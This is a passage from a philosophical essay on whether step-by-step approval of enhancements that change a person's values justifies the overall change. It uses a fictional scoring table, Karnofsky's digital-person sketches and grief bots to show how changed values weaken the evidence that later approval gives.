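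The *double reversal test*, a second version of the test, addresses people who defend the status quo by appealing to the burdens and risks of change. Suppose poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and a permanent gene therapy would raise people's intelligence just enough to compensate. Most people would approve. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and everyone will become cleverer than they were before the poisoning unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that if the higher intelligence is acceptable in that case, using the therapy without the poison would also have been good.

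In a footnote, they repeat the story until average intelligence is far above today's, and ask at which point people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison. It is hard to name such a point. But the earlier rounds have changed the people who judge each new one, so approval of every round doesn't show that the original population would approve of the result.

### Five enhancements, each of them welcome

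Suppose Ines can have five enhancements, several years apart. Each makes her somewhat cleverer and slightly changes what she cares about. Each row of the table shows how she would score every stage, from no enhancements to all five, by the values she holds at one point in the sequence.

| Whose values | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines at stage 0 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 1 | −6 |
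| Ines at stage 1 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Ines at stage 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Ines at stage 3 | −6 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Ines at stage 4 | −15 | −6 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Ines at stage 5 | −26 | −15 | −6 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

Before the first enhancement, Ines scores stage 1 at 10 and her present stage at 9, so she goes ahead. Afterwards she scores stage 1 at 9 and her old life at 6, so she is glad she did. The same happens at every step. But the unenhanced Ines scores stage 5 at −6 and would much rather stay as she is. Each of these comparisons uses scores from a single row, so none requires putting different selves on one scale.

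Ines's approval of each step carries some weight, because nobody forced her and her values each time were close to those of the woman who would live with the result. Each new stage was also similar enough to her life at the time for her to imagine it fairly well, though she could not have imagined stage 5 that well at the start. But approving each step is not the same as approving the whole change, because she judged each step by a slightly different standard.

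Gradual change is one of several conditions that Bostrom thinks would help a person remain herself. The others include choosing each step freely, keeping her old abilities and being able to use them from time to time, and keeping her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her relationships. Keeping her basic desires would probably do more than gradual change to prevent the conflict in the table. If the Ines of stage 5 still cared about most of what she cared about at stage 0, the Ines of stage 0 would have less reason to reject her.

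Agar points out that dementia is terrible even when it comes on gradually, so slowness isn't enough. But people with dementia don't usually welcome each stage in advance. A closer comparison would be a drug that makes someone slightly less curious and slightly happier to be that way. A woman who used to read difficult novels might approve of each dose both before and after taking it, and after five doses be content to stare at a wall. The table would describe her as well as it describes Ines, so we can't use approval at each step to tell improvement from decline.

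If the unenhanced Ines could make herself stop at stage 1, she should have the first enhancement. But at stage 1 she will want to continue, and if she can't prevent that, accepting the first enhancement means accepting all five. Suppose she would spend equal periods at stages 1 to 5. By her present values, those periods are worth 10 + 9 + 6 + 1 − 6 = 20, while five periods without any enhancement are worth 45. In that case she should refuse the first enhancement, even though she would like it, because it would lead to the later ones.

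Her score of −6 for stage 5 could also be a mistake. Each enhancement may teach her something, making the later scores better informed, or it may only shift her tastes. Blackford recommends approaching radical enhancement through moderate steps, with regular stocktakes and decisions about whether to go on. But Ines would vote to continue at every stocktake. The stocktakes would be more useful if she had written down her original values and her reasons for them, and had to explain each time why she had abandoned any of those values. For example, finding out that working alone isn't lonely would be a better reason than no longer minding being lonely.

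### Trying it and coming back

Ines would be safer if she could spend a month at stage 5 and then return. If she hated it, she would have lost only a month. If she came back with her original values and still wanted to live at stage 5, that would be stronger evidence than approval at each step, because she would be judging stage 5 by those values after experiencing it.

However, she might return knowing little about stage 5. If she lost the ability to imagine it along with the faculties she had there, she could remember saying that it was wonderful but not what was wonderful about it.

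If returning is optional, Ines may decide at the end of the month to stay. She would be following her new preferences, and she would do the same whether stage 5 had shown her something valuable or had just made her want to stay. The option to return protects her only against changes that leave her wanting to return.

She could agree in advance to an automatic return. Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* shows what might go wrong with such an agreement. His digital people are computer simulations of particular people, living in virtual environments. In one sketch, a digital person with a deadline orders a temporary copy of herself to write half of a report and then cease to exist. The copy wakes in a hotel room, remembers placing the order, and is horrified to find that she is the copy. She has the same values as the original, but the original had pictured herself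 as the permanent one. When the copy refuses, the company lets her choose between retiring to a community that runs very slowly and staying on as something like an identical twin.

At the end of her month, the enhanced Ines may object even more strongly, because her values have changed as well as her position. Sending her back would override the only Ines who exists at that moment, but letting her stay would break the promise that persuaded the unenhanced Ines to take part. The organizers would have to decide beforehand whose wishes should prevail, and they couldn't settle that by running the trial.

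### Choosing for many people at once

Unlike Ines, who decides for herself, some people decide for many others. Unfamiliar experiences and changing preferences complicate many kinds of decisions, but in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, Sebo and Paul (2019) think they are especially pressing problems in effective altruism, the project of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.

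Suppose a foundation could pay for an emotional enhancement for a million people, of whom only 30 percent want it now but 90 percent would be glad of it afterwards. The foundation should enhance everyone if it goes by their later wishes, but not if it goes by their present ones. Ines might reasonably gamble out of curiosity about who she would become, but the foundation's curiosity is no reason to gamble with other people's lives. It could avoid imposing the enhancement on anyone by offering it only to those who ask.

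A voluntary change can still leave people with little choice, as in Karnofsky's other sketch. A clinic removes a person's brain, slices it up and scans it to create a digital version of her. An adventurous woman called Alice has this done and reports that she has no regrets and her back pain is gone. Over the following years, others convert because they are dying, because an employer needs them to work at digital speed, or because their families already have. Eventually nearly everyone has converted, and the best jobs are digital.

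Alice's approval is better evidence than the vampires', because she seems to have kept her personality and most of her values. Karnofsky notes that it might be much harder for digital people to alter their personalities than their bodies. But Alice's report can't show that she survived the procedure, since a copy who wrongly believed she was Alice would say the same things.

The later conversions are weaker evidence about whether digital life is good. Suppose one of Alice's friends scores her physical life at 80 when everyone she knows is physical, and that score falls steadily to 20 as they convert. She scores digital life at 30 if she would be the only one there, rising steadily to 70 if everyone she knows is there. Once half of them have converted, both lives score 50, and if any more convert, she should too. When everyone has converted, her life scores 70 instead of the original 80, even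 though she made the best choice available at every point and her values never changed. If digital life then changes her values, she may come to score it at 95 and forget she ever had doubts.

A technology could also change everyone's values without anybody moving to a new world. In Bioethics Today, Alice Elizabeth Kelley and Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby discuss *grief bots*, chatbots or artificial voices that imitate a dead person using records of her conversations. One man, Sun Kai, talks every day to an avatar of his dead mother. Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby argue that grieving helps people understand what they have lost, and even helps determine what the loss is. So if most bereaved people used grief bots, people in general might come to understand death and loss differently.

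Today someone who has never used a grief bot can say whether Sun Kai's conversations with one seem comforting or sad. If everybody grew up with grief bots, nobody could judge such conversations from the experience of living without them. People would still have old letters and novels about mourning, but growing up with the bots would shape how they read them. They might pity earlier generations for mourning without bots, and they might be right to, but their pity would be weak evidence that the change had been good.

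It doesn't follow that a society should refuse every change of this kind. Blackford observes that if earlier generations had foreseen some of the changes we now welcome, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos, they might have blocked them. But people in a society that had changed for the worse might be equally grateful that nobody had stopped the change. Blackford is more worried by the scale and speed of radical enhancement, since there is no obvious limit to what might happen in a short time. He advises people to make the worst possible outcome, judged by their present values, as mild as they can, and to avoid enhancements that would weaken their empathy for one another.

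Some societies can learn by watching others go first. If one country adopted grief bots a generation before its neighbor, people in the neighboring country could see how mourning changed and decide whether they wanted the same. But they would be judging with values the bots had not yet shaped, so they might miss what users had come to appreciate. They would also have to hold off for a generation, which would be difficult if, as in Karnofsky's sketch, their friends and employers had already switched.
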